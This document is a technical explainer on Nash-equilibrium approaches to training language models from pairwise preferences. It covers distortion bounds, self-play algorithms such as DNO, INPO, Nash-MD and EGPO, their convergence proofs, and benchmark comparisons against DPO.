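The distortion of a method is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. Gölz and colleagues derive these bounds for unlimited data:

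| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially in β |

The distortion of NLHF is exactly (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)). When β = 4.6, this is about 2.35, so the policy achieves at least about 43% of the best possible average utility. No method can guarantee a lower distortion if each user supplies a single comparison.

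Some loss is unavoidable because a comparison can't fully register a strong preference. Take β = 4.6, and suppose that 19% of users give one response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 81% give that response 0 and every other response 0.1. The special response then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other response. Its average utility is 0.19, against 0.08 for the others, but the comparisons don't reveal this difference. The 19% care ten times as much as the rest, but they can only show it by picking the special response nearly every time.

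The proof for NLHF is short. Let U(π) be the average utility of a policy π, and let ℓ be the average slope of the curve 1/(1 + exp(−z)) between z = 0 and z = β. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and Gölz and colleagues use these two slopes to show that

P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ β × (U(π)/4 − ℓ × U(π′))

Now let π be the NLHF policy and π′ the policy with the highest average utility. The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons with π′, so the left side is at least zero, and therefore U(π′)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), the figure above. The argument still works with a KL limit, because the limit applies to both players, so the NLHF policy still wins at least half of its comparisons with the best permitted policy.

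RLHF has no such protection. Gölz and colleagues show how it can fail in a case with three responses, a, b and c. Most users love c, like a slightly and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority loves b. Nearly all comparisons involving a or b are against c. Both usually lose, but the minority's support lets b beat c slightly more often than a does, so the reward model scores b higher. The reference policy almost never produces c, and the KL limit keeps the trained policy from producing it either. That leaves a and b, which the data rarely compare directly, and RLHF picks b. The loss grows exponentially with β, and it is unbounded if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently.

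*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) defends RLHF against this result. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The new paper attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that people compared and those that the reference policy produces. In a representative range of KL penalties, RLHF with reward clipping, which caps the scores, has distortion of order β × B, up to logarithmic factors. Here B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency under the reference policy. If the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, the best possible rate up to a constant.

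Because B is a logarithm, it grows slowly. Responses that are 1,000 times as common in one source as in the other give a B of about 7, and a ratio of a million only doubles it. A summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers calls the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". A developer who uses RLHF can avoid this mismatch by collecting comparisons of responses that the reference policy itself produces. Comparisons of responses from a very different model carry more risk, which makes NLHF's stronger guarantee more useful.

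A worst-case bound doesn't show which method does better on a particular prompt. If every annotator in the running example gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their third, always answering B gives an average utility of 0.55 and the equilibrium gives 0.50. If second choices are worth only 0.1, the votes stay the same but A becomes the best answer, with an average of 0.425 against B's 0.39.

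Average utility is also only one possible goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a designer who cares about equality would choose the first. With only one comparison per person, the designer can't tell which response is the more equal one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population and optimise for either goal.

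### Are random answers acceptable?

Language models already draw their responses at random, and the equilibrium adds disagreement between answers only where no answer has majority support against all the others. Users seeking good advice may object to an answer drawn by lot, but GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were rarely inconsistent in the tests by Xu and colleagues, so the issue may not arise on most prompts. Where it does, a majority would prefer some other answer to whichever one the model always gave.

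This defence works for a choice between three styles of poem but fails where consistency matters. Two people who ask about the same legal deadline should get the same answer. If B in the running example were harmful, showing it only 20% of the time would offer little safety, since a user who asked ten times would have an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. A designer can rule out harmful responses before the game begins, or use the leader's target, which gives a single answer, though that answer can lie outside the Smith set. Errors in the preference model can also create cycles that people's preferences don't contain, and the policy would then mix answers for no good reason.

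A system can also handle disagreement without a lottery. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that show the user several answers or select a policy to fit the user's stated preferences. In the running example, either approach would serve the three groups better than a lottery that gives most people something other than their first choice.

### Are preferences the right thing to satisfy?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor stand-in for values, a deeper objection that applies to all three targets. Preferences leave out much of what people mean by words such as "kind" or "fair", and some values may have no common scale on which to weigh them. Theories of rational choice also don't establish which preferences are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their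 social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards.

NLHF addresses part of this. It works from pairwise choices, which may form cycles, so it doesn't require a common scale. But it doesn't address whether the preferences are acceptable, and its guarantees can make that problem worse. If most annotators prefer a flattering reply to each of the honest ones, the flattering reply is a Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet-consistent method will always give it.

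One option is to change what the comparisons measure. Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters, and each principle ranks responses by how well they meet it. They prove that if the reward model is too simple, reward training can rank a response above one that every principle favours. Examples of such reward models include polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. The preference game avoids this error if the preference model is accurate and each principle ranks responses consistently. A response that every principle ranks below some alternative does worse than that alternative against the equilibrium mixture, so the equilibrium gives it zero probability.

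Principles can form a cycle just as groups of people can. If the 40%, 35% and 25% in the running example were the weights of three principles, the equilibrium would still mix the answers in the same proportions. The game takes the principles and their weights as given, so it can't replace the negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for.

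## Computing the equilibrium by self-play

In self-play, a model competes against its own responses. Training samples some responses, compares them and adjusts their probabilities. When preferences form a cycle, this basic update can move the policy away from the equilibrium, and much of the research in this area tries to fix that.

### One model for both players

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one model trained against itself can solve the preference game, because the game is symmetric. This avoids training two models against each other, which takes memory for both and is often unstable.

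The equilibrium needs only one policy. If policies p and q form an equilibrium, each wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent, so p playing against a copy of itself is also an equilibrium.

During training, a second copy of the model is unnecessary if both copies start with the same probabilities and follow the same update rule. Each copy faces the same opponent, so each response has the same win rate for both, and both make the same change. They therefore remain identical after every update.

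In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), a method from Swamy and colleagues, the model produces several responses and a preference model compares them in pairs. Each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Swamy and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, not language models.

### The multiplicative-weights update

The next policy should do well against the current policy π_t without moving far from it. One way to express this is to choose the π that maximises

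η × P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π, π_t)

where η is the learning rate. This is the RLHF objective with two substitutions: the reward is the win rate against the current policy, and the current policy takes the place of the reference policy. The solution therefore has the same exponential form:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t

The update multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of η times its win rate, then divides by the normalising constant Z_t so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

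In the running example, suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities. A wins 51.7% of its comparisons with this policy, B 53.3% and C 45%, counting each one's comparison with itself as 50%. With η = 5, the three multipliers are 13.2, 14.4 and 9.5, and the new probabilities are about 36%, 39% and 26%. B gains the most even though it has the smallest equilibrium share, because the update depends only on win rates against the current policy. Once B is common, A gains by beating it. C then gains by beating A, and B gains by beating C.

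The duality gap shows whether this circling leads anywhere. It is defined as

max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − min over π″ of P(π ≻ π″)

and in a symmetric game it equals twice the amount by which the best reply's win rate exceeds 50%. The table gives it in percentage points, both for the current policy and for the average of all policies so far, including the first.

| Updates | A | B | C | Gap of the current policy | Gap of the average |
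|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 36% | 39% | 26% | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 69% | 21% | 10% | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 66% | 3% | 31% | 11.8 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 19% | 11% | 70% | 29.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 20% | 75% | 5% | 21.4 | 2.6 |

After 20 updates the policy answers B three times out of four, and an opponent that always answers A would beat it 60.7% of the time. The average of the policies is about 43% A, 25% B and 31% C, much closer to the equilibrium's 50%, 20% and 30%.

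### Why the average converges and the last policy may not

Taking logarithms of the update turns the repeated multiplications into a sum. After T updates from equal probabilities over n responses, the win rate of any response y against the average policy π̄ is

P(y ≻ π̄) = [log(n × π_T(y)) + log Z_0 + … + log Z_{T−1}] / (ηT)

A probability can't exceed 1, so the first term is at most log n. A policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with itself, which limits each log Z_t to at most η/2 + η²/8. Together these give

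P(y ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + log(n)/(ηT) + η/8

No response can therefore beat the average policy by much after a long run with a small learning rate. With the best η, the duality gap is at most √(2 log(n)/T), so halving this bound takes four times as many updates.

For the last policy, the calculation goes the other way. In the running example every answer ties with the equilibrium policy π\*, so π\* ties with every policy. The update then changes the distance from equilibrium by

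KL(π\*, π_{t+1}) − KL(π\*, π_t) = log(average under π_t of exp(η × (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)))

The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and the average of P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 is zero, so the right side is never negative. Each update therefore moves the policy further from the equilibrium unless all the responses do equally well against the current policy. Over the 20 updates above, the distance grows from 0.07 to 0.72. A smaller learning rate slows the drift but doesn't reverse it.

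The cycle causes this problem. If there is a Condorcet winner and the learning rate is small enough, the winner's probability keeps growing and the last policy converges.

A policy can also beat its predecessor at every step while moving away from equilibrium. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a result in which each exact update produces a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with the previous one. In the example, the policy after 20 updates wins 52% of its comparisons with the policy after 19. A rising record against earlier versions is therefore weak evidence that training is approaching the equilibrium.

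Using the average policy would solve the problem in principle, but a developer would have to store every version of the model, which takes a lot of space for large models, and pick one at random for each response. Averaging the networks' weights takes less space but produces a different policy. Cai and colleagues therefore divide the two-player methods into those with average-iterate guarantees and those with last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

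### From the update to a trainable loss

Calculating Z_t would require the win rate of every possible response. A comparison of two responses, y and y′, avoids this because Z_t is the same for both and cancels:

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π_{t+1}(y′)/π_t(y′)) = η × [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)]

The left side contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Training can therefore adjust the new policy to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. In the first update above, A's win rate is 6.7 points higher than C's. Multiplying this difference by 5 gives 0.33, so A should end up exp(0.33) = 1.40 times as likely as C, which matches their updated probabilities of 35.7% and 25.6%.

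The win rates on the right side are averages over the current policy's responses, but training doesn't need their exact values. It can instead draw a third response from the current policy and check whether y and y′ each beat it. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, prove that the gradient stays correct on average when these yes-or-no results replace the win rates. If y and y′ both come from the current policy, a single comparison between them is enough.

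Several methods differ mainly in how they fit this relation:

- Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024, passes both sides through the logistic function and uses a cross-entropy loss, as in training a classifier. Its practical version replaces the win rates with ratings and trains on selected pairs.
- SPPO, whose full name is also Self-Play Preference Optimization, fits each response separately and approximates log Z_t by η/2. In the first update above, η/2 is 2.5 and the exact value is 2.516.
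- Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) fits pairs of responses and adds a KL penalty towards the reference policy.

### Mixing with the reference policy

The KL penalty also helps to stop the circling. Munos and colleagues use it in Nash-MD, short for Nash mirror descent. With β for the strength of the penalty, the method first mixes the current policy with the reference policy and then updates the mixture π̃_t:

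π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) × π_ref(y)^(ηβ)
π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π̃_t))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The opponent is also the mixture, which distinguishes Nash-MD from ordinary online mirror descent, where the update starts from the mixture but measures win rates against π_t. Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

KL(π\*_β, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) × KL(π\*_β, π_t) + 2η²

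where π\*_β is the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. The first term shrinks the distance, and the second is the error from taking a step of finite size. If the learning rate falls as 2/(β(t + 2)), the distance after T updates is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)).

The policy then converges to the penalised equilibrium, which can differ noticeably from the original one. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probabilities and β = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium is about 44% A, 32% B and 24% C. B is now more common than C, and the duality gap in the original game is 4.9 points. The designer may want this, since the penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the preference model is reliable. But proving that the policy converges to the penalised equilibrium doesn't guarantee that it wins at least 50% of the time against every opponent.

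Ordinary mirror descent can also reach an equilibrium when the preferences can nearly be described by giving each response a score. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a last-iterate convergence guarantee, with a rate that depends on how closely such scores fit the preferences. When the fit is close enough, the method converges even without the term that keeps each policy near the previous one.

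### Looking one step ahead

Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO), the method that Zhou and colleagues introduce, calculates where the basic update would lead and then updates the original policy using win rates against that predicted policy:

log π_{t+½}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t) + constant
log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_{t+½}) + constant

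The running example shows the effect even without the penalty. With equal starting probabilities and η = 5, the predicted policy is 36% A, 39% B and 26% C, as before. A does best against that policy, so the actual update produces about 40% A, 36% B and 25% C. This reduces the distance from equilibrium from 0.069 to 0.058, whereas the basic update raises it to 0.085. After 20 such updates, the policy is 53% A, 17% B and 30% C, with a duality gap of 1.9 points instead of 21.4. Each update needs two sets of win rates, so it takes about twice as much computation as the basic update.

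With the penalty and exact win rates, Zhou and colleagues prove that

KL(π\*_β, π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T × KL(π\*_β, π_0)

The distance shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per update (linear convergence). With β proportional to a target duality gap ε, EGPO can also reach that gap in the original game in about 1/ε updates. Random errors in the win rates don't change the convergence speed, but they keep the policy some distance from the equilibrium.

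Guaranteed convergence slows as the number of responses, n, grows, because the learning rate η may be at most 1/(β + 2n + 1). With β = 0.1 and three responses, about 325 updates guarantee a hundredfold reduction in the distance. With a million responses, the same guarantee takes about 92 million updates. Nash-MD's bound doesn't depend on n, but with β = 0.1 it guarantees a distance of 0.01 only after 80,000 updates. These are worst-case bounds, and training may be much faster in practice.

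Optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) looks ahead with less computation by using the previous step's win rates to make its prediction. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that OMWU converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game, with no penalty, after an initial period in which the policy may oscillate. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. The three-answer example has one, but adding answer D, which loses to all the others, removes it. A language model's possible responses always include nonsense that loses to any sensible reply, so the condition is unrealistic unless the set of responses is restricted. Even then, the guaranteed speed depends on the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability, and with n responses that probability can't exceed 1/n.

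### Moving the anchor

A third approach solves a series of easier games. A strong penalty makes a game easier to solve but pulls its equilibrium towards the anchor, the policy that the penalty favours. COMAL, a convergent meta-algorithm for alignment, solves one penalised game, uses the solution as the next anchor, and repeats. The pull weakens as the anchor approaches the equilibrium of the original game. Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) also updates its anchor periodically.

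*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed and a moving anchor in Nash Prox, which an earlier version of the paper called Nash Mirror Prox. One penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, and another, with weight β/α, keeps it near the previous stage's solution. If each stage is solved exactly, the distance to the penalised equilibrium after k stages is at most (1 + α/2)^(−k) times the initial distance. A larger α reduces the number of stages but makes each one harder to solve. The practical version updates the moving anchor without first solving each stage. This anchor is a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the trained model's weights.

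The table compares the methods, mostly using the rates listed by Zhou et al. and Chen et al. "Original" means the game without a KL penalty, and ε is the target duality gap.

| Method | Main change to the basic update | Policy covered | Guarantee under ideal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Win rate among the model's own responses as reward | Average | About 1/ε² updates, original game |
| DNO | Cross-entropy loss on log-ratios | Average | Approaches the original equilibrium |
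| SPPO | Separate fit for each response | Average | About 1/ε² updates, original game |
| ONPO (optimistic Nash policy optimization) | Prediction from earlier win rates | Average | About 1/ε updates, original game |
| INPO | KL penalty, fit on pairs | Last | Error falls as 1/T in the penalised game, if log-ratios stay bounded |
| Nash-MD | Mixture with the reference policy as opponent | Last | Distance falls as 1/T, penalised game |
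| MPO | Moving anchor | Last | Linear in the penalised game; also reaches the original equilibrium |
| COMAL | Series of penalised games | Last | Approaches the original equilibrium |
| EGPO | Look-ahead step | Last | Linear in the penalised game; about 1/ε updates in the original |
| Nash Prox | Fixed and moving anchors | Last | Linear in the number of stages, penalised game |
| OMWU | Look-ahead from earlier win rates | Last | Linear in the original game, if an equilibrium uses every response |

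For MPO in the original game, Zhou and colleagues list only eventual convergence, while Chen and colleagues list convergence in about 1/ε² updates.

### What the proofs assume and neural networks break

Most of these proofs treat the policy as a table in which training can set each response's probability separately. But a neural network shares its weights across all responses, so raising the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others. This makes three assumptions doubtful.

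The first assumption is that each update is exact. Many methods define the next policy as the one that minimises a loss, but training takes only a few gradient steps towards it before the next update. Zhou and colleagues point out that the resulting errors accumulate and that the proofs usually ignore them. When the policy is a table of probabilities, a single gradient step on EGPO's loss reproduces its update exactly. But this requires drawing y and y′ uniformly from all possible responses, almost all of which are meaningless strings of tokens. Their experiment approximated uniform sampling by choosing among the ten most likely tokens at each position, with extra randomness.

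Proofs also assume that the policy class contains the target of each update. Tsai and colleagues note that a neural network is not guaranteed to satisfy this assumption, or to keep the log-ratios within the bounds that DNO's proof requires.

The remaining assumption is that the training data have good coverage. A loss constrains the policy only on responses in the data, so the policy can drift on others. The error bound in DNO's guarantee grows with a coefficient that measures how poorly the data cover the responses that matter, so the guarantee is weak when coverage is poor.

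The size of the response space weakens even the guarantee for the average policy. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100 texts of 100 tokens, so log n is about 1,082. By the bound above, reaching a duality gap of 10 points from a uniform start could take 216,000 exact updates.

Tiapkin and colleagues address part of the problem by analysing policies with shared parameters. They prove that simple self-play reaches the penalised equilibrium if the KL penalty is strong enough, but they leave open whether that condition is necessary. Nash Prox doesn't need such a strong KL penalty, because its second penalty stabilises each stage. Their theorem still assumes that the parameters affect the policy in a well-behaved way, and any limit on what the network can represent leaves an error in the result.

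They also fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google. In comparisons judged by a separate model, Nash Prox won 56% against simple self-play and 53% against an online version of DPO, which doesn't aim for a Nash equilibrium. They left out EGPO and Nash-MD because the available implementations would have taken around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

Noisy feedback is another difficulty. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) studies players who learn only the noisy result of each round. After t rounds, the average policy's error can fall as t^(−1/2), but the last policy's error can fall only as t^(−1/4) if the guarantee must hold with high probability. If each player also sees the opponent's moves, the last policy's error can fall as t^(−1/2) too. Self-play resembles the case where players see each other's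 moves, because the training program has access to both responses.

The duality gap is hard to measure for text because doing so requires finding the best reply among all possible policies. Testing a model against a few opponents gives only a lower bound. A designer can estimate the gap more stringently by freezing the policy and training a new opponent to beat it. Even a gap of zero would only show that the policy is at equilibrium under the preference model, which may be wrong.

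### The EGPO experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on Gemma-2-2B, another small Google model. They fine-tuned one copy on open preference datasets and treated its judgements as the true preferences. A second copy, fine-tuned on example instructions, was both the reference policy and the starting point for training. They trained with each method for ten epochs on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with β = 0.1 and responses of at most 64 tokens. For each method, they kept the two checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with the highest win rates against the reference policy, then compared these checkpoints using ten responses to each of 100 test prompts.

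| Method | Win rate against the reference policy | EGPO's win rate against the method |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77% | – |
| Nash-MD | 73% | 53–56% |
| Online mirror descent | 72–73% | 56–58% |
| MPO | 70–72% | 51–53% |
| Self-play on the policy's own samples | 66–67% | 65–66% |
| Nash-MD with policy gradients | 55% | 74% |

EGPO won every comparison, but its lead over MPO is small. With 1,000 independent pairs of responses, the standard error of a win rate can be as high as 1.6 points, and it can be higher when pairs share a prompt, because those pairs are not independent. The experiment also used the same preference model for the training signal, checkpoint selection and evaluation. It therefore tests how well each method optimises that model, but does not show whether people would prefer EGPO's responses.

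Implementation made a larger difference than the choice between the leading methods. Nash-MD reached 73% with the log-ratio loss and 55% with policy gradients. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss, but the two versions also sampled responses differently. Sampling alone seems to matter. Mirror descent drew its training pairs from a broader distribution that approximates uniform sampling, and it beat self-play on the policy's own samples with 58–59%.

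Zhou and colleagues also report that the preferences they used as ground truth were non-transitive, because MPO beat Nash-MD directly, with a win rate of 51–54%, but had a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the reference policy. These results don't form a cycle, since both methods beat the reference policy. All the reported win rates between different methods fit one ranking, from best to worst: EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, mirror descent, self-play on the policy's own samples, Nash-MD with policy gradients, and the reference policy.

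The result does conflict with a single Bradley-Terry score per model. One Nash-MD checkpoint had a win rate of 72.8% against the reference policy, and one MPO checkpoint had a win rate of 53.6% against that Nash-MD checkpoint. The log-odds relation then implies a win rate of 75.6% for the MPO checkpoint against the reference policy, but the actual rate was 71.9%. This mismatch is weak evidence about the preferences themselves, because win rates averaged over many prompts can break the relation even when the preferences on every prompt satisfy it.

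## Running preference-game training and measuring the gain

Tsai and colleagues rebuilt the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) from its published description and used it to train two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. The runs date from 2024, so the models are old, but the researchers described their procedure in enough detail to repeat and removed parts of it to see what each contributes.

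### The recipe

The model in training is the student, and a stronger model is the teacher, GPT-4o in the main runs. The prompts are the 64,000 or so in UltraFeedback, split into three sets so that each round uses new ones. A round has six steps:

1. Draw five responses to each prompt from the student.
2. Add the teacher's own response to the prompt.
3. Ask the teacher to rate all six responses in one query, from 0 to 6. The rubric rewards relevance, correctness and concision.
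4. Form pairs in which the winner has a rating of at least 5 and the loser is at least two points lower. A one-point lead is enough when a student response beats the teacher's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own responses highly.
5. Add some older pairs without rating them again, up to 30% of those used in the previous round and 15% of those from the round before.
6. Train the student on all these pairs once, using the DPO loss. The reference policy is the student as it was at the start of the round.

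The updated student then starts the next round. Tsai and colleagues ran three.

Suppose the student's five responses to a prompt are rated 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and the teacher's response is rated 5. The response rated 6 beats the teacher's response and the three weakest student responses. The student and teacher responses rated 5 each beat the two rated 3. The prompt therefore yields eight pairs, and a student response wins six of them.

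Three rounds took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs and used about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o. Roughly half the calls produced the teacher's responses and half produced ratings.

### Where the recipe departs from the theory

The exact update requires each response's win rate against the current policy. Five samples give only a rough estimate, and they go out of date as training changes the policy during the round. In self-play, responses are compared only with others from the same policy, so adding the teacher's response also changes the opponent.

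The ratings are a larger departure because one list of scores puts the six responses in a single order, so the pairs for a prompt can't form a cycle. If GPT-4o rated the running example's three answers together, it might give A 5, B 4 and C 3, and the majority preference for C over A would be missing from the data. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) regard side-by-side rating as a "best-effort general preference model" because the annotator sees the candidates together. A response's rating can then depend on its competitors, which a fixed reward model doesn't allow, but the cycles that motivate the preference game still don't appear in the training data. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how the method handles cycles.

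The margin in step 4 compensates for a mismatch in the loss. In theory, the target probability for a pair is

σ(P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this target is at most 73%. The DPO loss instead uses a target of 100% for every pair. Rosset and colleagues point out that multiplying the win rates and the KL coefficient by the same constant leaves the exact update unchanged but moves the targets towards 100%. If two win rates differ by 0.5, a constant of about 6 gives a target of 95%. If they differ by 0.1, the constant must be about 29, and large constants weaken the guarantee. Rosset and colleagues therefore keep only pairs with a wide gap. But they can only observe the gap in ratings, and it is not known what difference in win rates two points on the rubric corresponds to.

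The older pairs come from contests between earlier versions of the student, so they don't measure success against the current version. DNO's guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, but the recipe produces a single model after three rounds.

### What the runs achieved

Tsai and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0. For each of its 805 prompts, a judge compares the model's response with a fixed opponent's. The length-controlled win rate uses a regression to correct for differences in length. GPT-4o was both judge and opponent for these results:

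| Length-controlled win rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| Offline DPO, on existing responses | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| Larger model of the same family | 41.4% | 23.1% |

The trained Llama model scored higher than the 70B version, but other methods can do this too. Tsai and colleagues cite SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, which raised the older Llama-3-8B to 44.7% on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, where Llama-3-70B scored 34.4%.

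When a larger open-weight model replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%. Tsai and colleagues didn't record which model wrote the teacher's responses in these runs, so the result shows only that the ratings don't have to come from a proprietary model.

They also removed parts of the recipe, using Llama in a separate set of runs:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
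|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's response always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No older pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6 to 10 points. The version without older pairs started from a different checkpoint, so it should be compared with a run that scored 44.9%. The raw win rates changed much less, and two versions roughly matched or beat the full recipe on that measure. The case for the full recipe therefore depends on the length correction, which Tsai and colleagues haven't validated for responses this long.

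Other settings had little effect. Varying the number of student samples per prompt from one to seven changed the length-controlled rate by at most 2.1 points. In another set of runs, a five-point margin left only 1,815 pairs and gave a score of 38.1%, while a one-point margin left 148,764 pairs and gave 36.6%.

### Does the gain come from the equilibrium?

Practical DNO uses the DPO loss, so comparing it with ordinary DPO tests the choice of training pairs. The comparison can't show whether aiming for an equilibrium helps. The two obvious alternative explanations for any gain are the strong teacher and the fresh samples from the student.

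The teacher matters in this recipe, because without its responses Llama gained only 5.3 points over the untrained model instead of 12.2. Removing those responses also changed the number and mix of pairs, so the difference isn't an exact measure of the teacher's contribution. According to Tsai and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that directly imitating GPT-4's responses worked better than the AI-feedback pipelines they studied. Tsai and colleagues didn't test direct imitation of GPT-4o's responses as a control.

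As a control for fresh sampling, Rosset and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from three rounds of DNO and trained the original model on them in one go. This model had a length-controlled win rate of 18.6%, compared with 22.6% for DNO and 10.8% for the starting model. The pairs were the same, so working in rounds seems to help. But the shuffled version scored higher on MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers to 80 multi-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10. It scored 7.70, compared with 7.48 for DNO.

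A strong teacher isn't necessary for a large gain. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced INPO, used no teacher responses, and its annotators were an 8B reward model and an 8B preference model. Its main baseline, iterative DPO, draws fresh responses in every round, like INPO, so it is a fairer comparison than offline DPO. An overlapping team repeated the comparison in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025). *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025), whose own method has more than two players, adds results for SimPO and results from a newer judge, GPT-5-mini. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

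| Source | Starting model and labels | DPO | SimPO | SPPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* | Llama-3-8B, reward model | 28.3% | – | – | 37.6% |
| *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* | Llama-3-8B, preference model | 28.5% | – | 32.8% | 42.6% |
| *Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* | Llama-3-8B, preference model | 28.3% | – | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| *Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* | Mistral-7B, preference model | 32.0% | – | 33.1% | 35.3% |
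| *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* | Gemma-2-9B, reward model | 54.4% | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |

The DPO column shows iterative DPO for Llama and Mistral, and standard DPO for Gemma.

The first row is the most informative because INPO led iterative DPO by 9.3 points there, even though a reward model's labels contain no cycles. With a preference model the lead was 14.1 points, so about two thirds of it appeared without cycles. The rest may come from better labels, since earlier work cited in the INPO paper found that preference models beat Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench.

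INPO's KL penalty towards the original reference policy explains little of the lead, because removing it lowered scores by only 1.0 to 2.2 points. DPO's loss also keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens, while INPO's is lowest at a fixed gap. A fixed target could help by limiting overfitting, whether or not the policy approaches an equilibrium, and these experiments don't show whether the lead comes from less overfitting or from progress towards an equilibrium.

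The size of the lead also varies. In the repeat, it was 15.9 points for Llama but 3.3 for Mistral. For Gemma, INPO beat DPO by 1.7 points and SimPO by 0.9. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, the Gemma model trained with INPO led the DPO version by 2.4 points, and the SPPO version scored below the untrained model.

Models trained with game methods also did better in head-to-head comparisons, by varying margins. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in the original NLHF experiments, on a summarisation task, a Nash-trained model won 59.8% of comparisons with the same model trained by RLHF. Nash Prox's lead over online DPO in the experiment by Tiapkin and colleagues was much smaller.

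AlpacaEval is also a poor test of the equilibrium idea because its opponent is fixed. In the running example, always answering B does better than the equilibrium policy against an opponent that picks the three answers equally often, so a benchmark with that opponent would rank the more exploitable policy first. The equilibrium's advantage appears only against an opponent that adapts, and none of the language-model results above include one. Zhou and colleagues plot the duality gap for small simulated games but report only win rates for language models.

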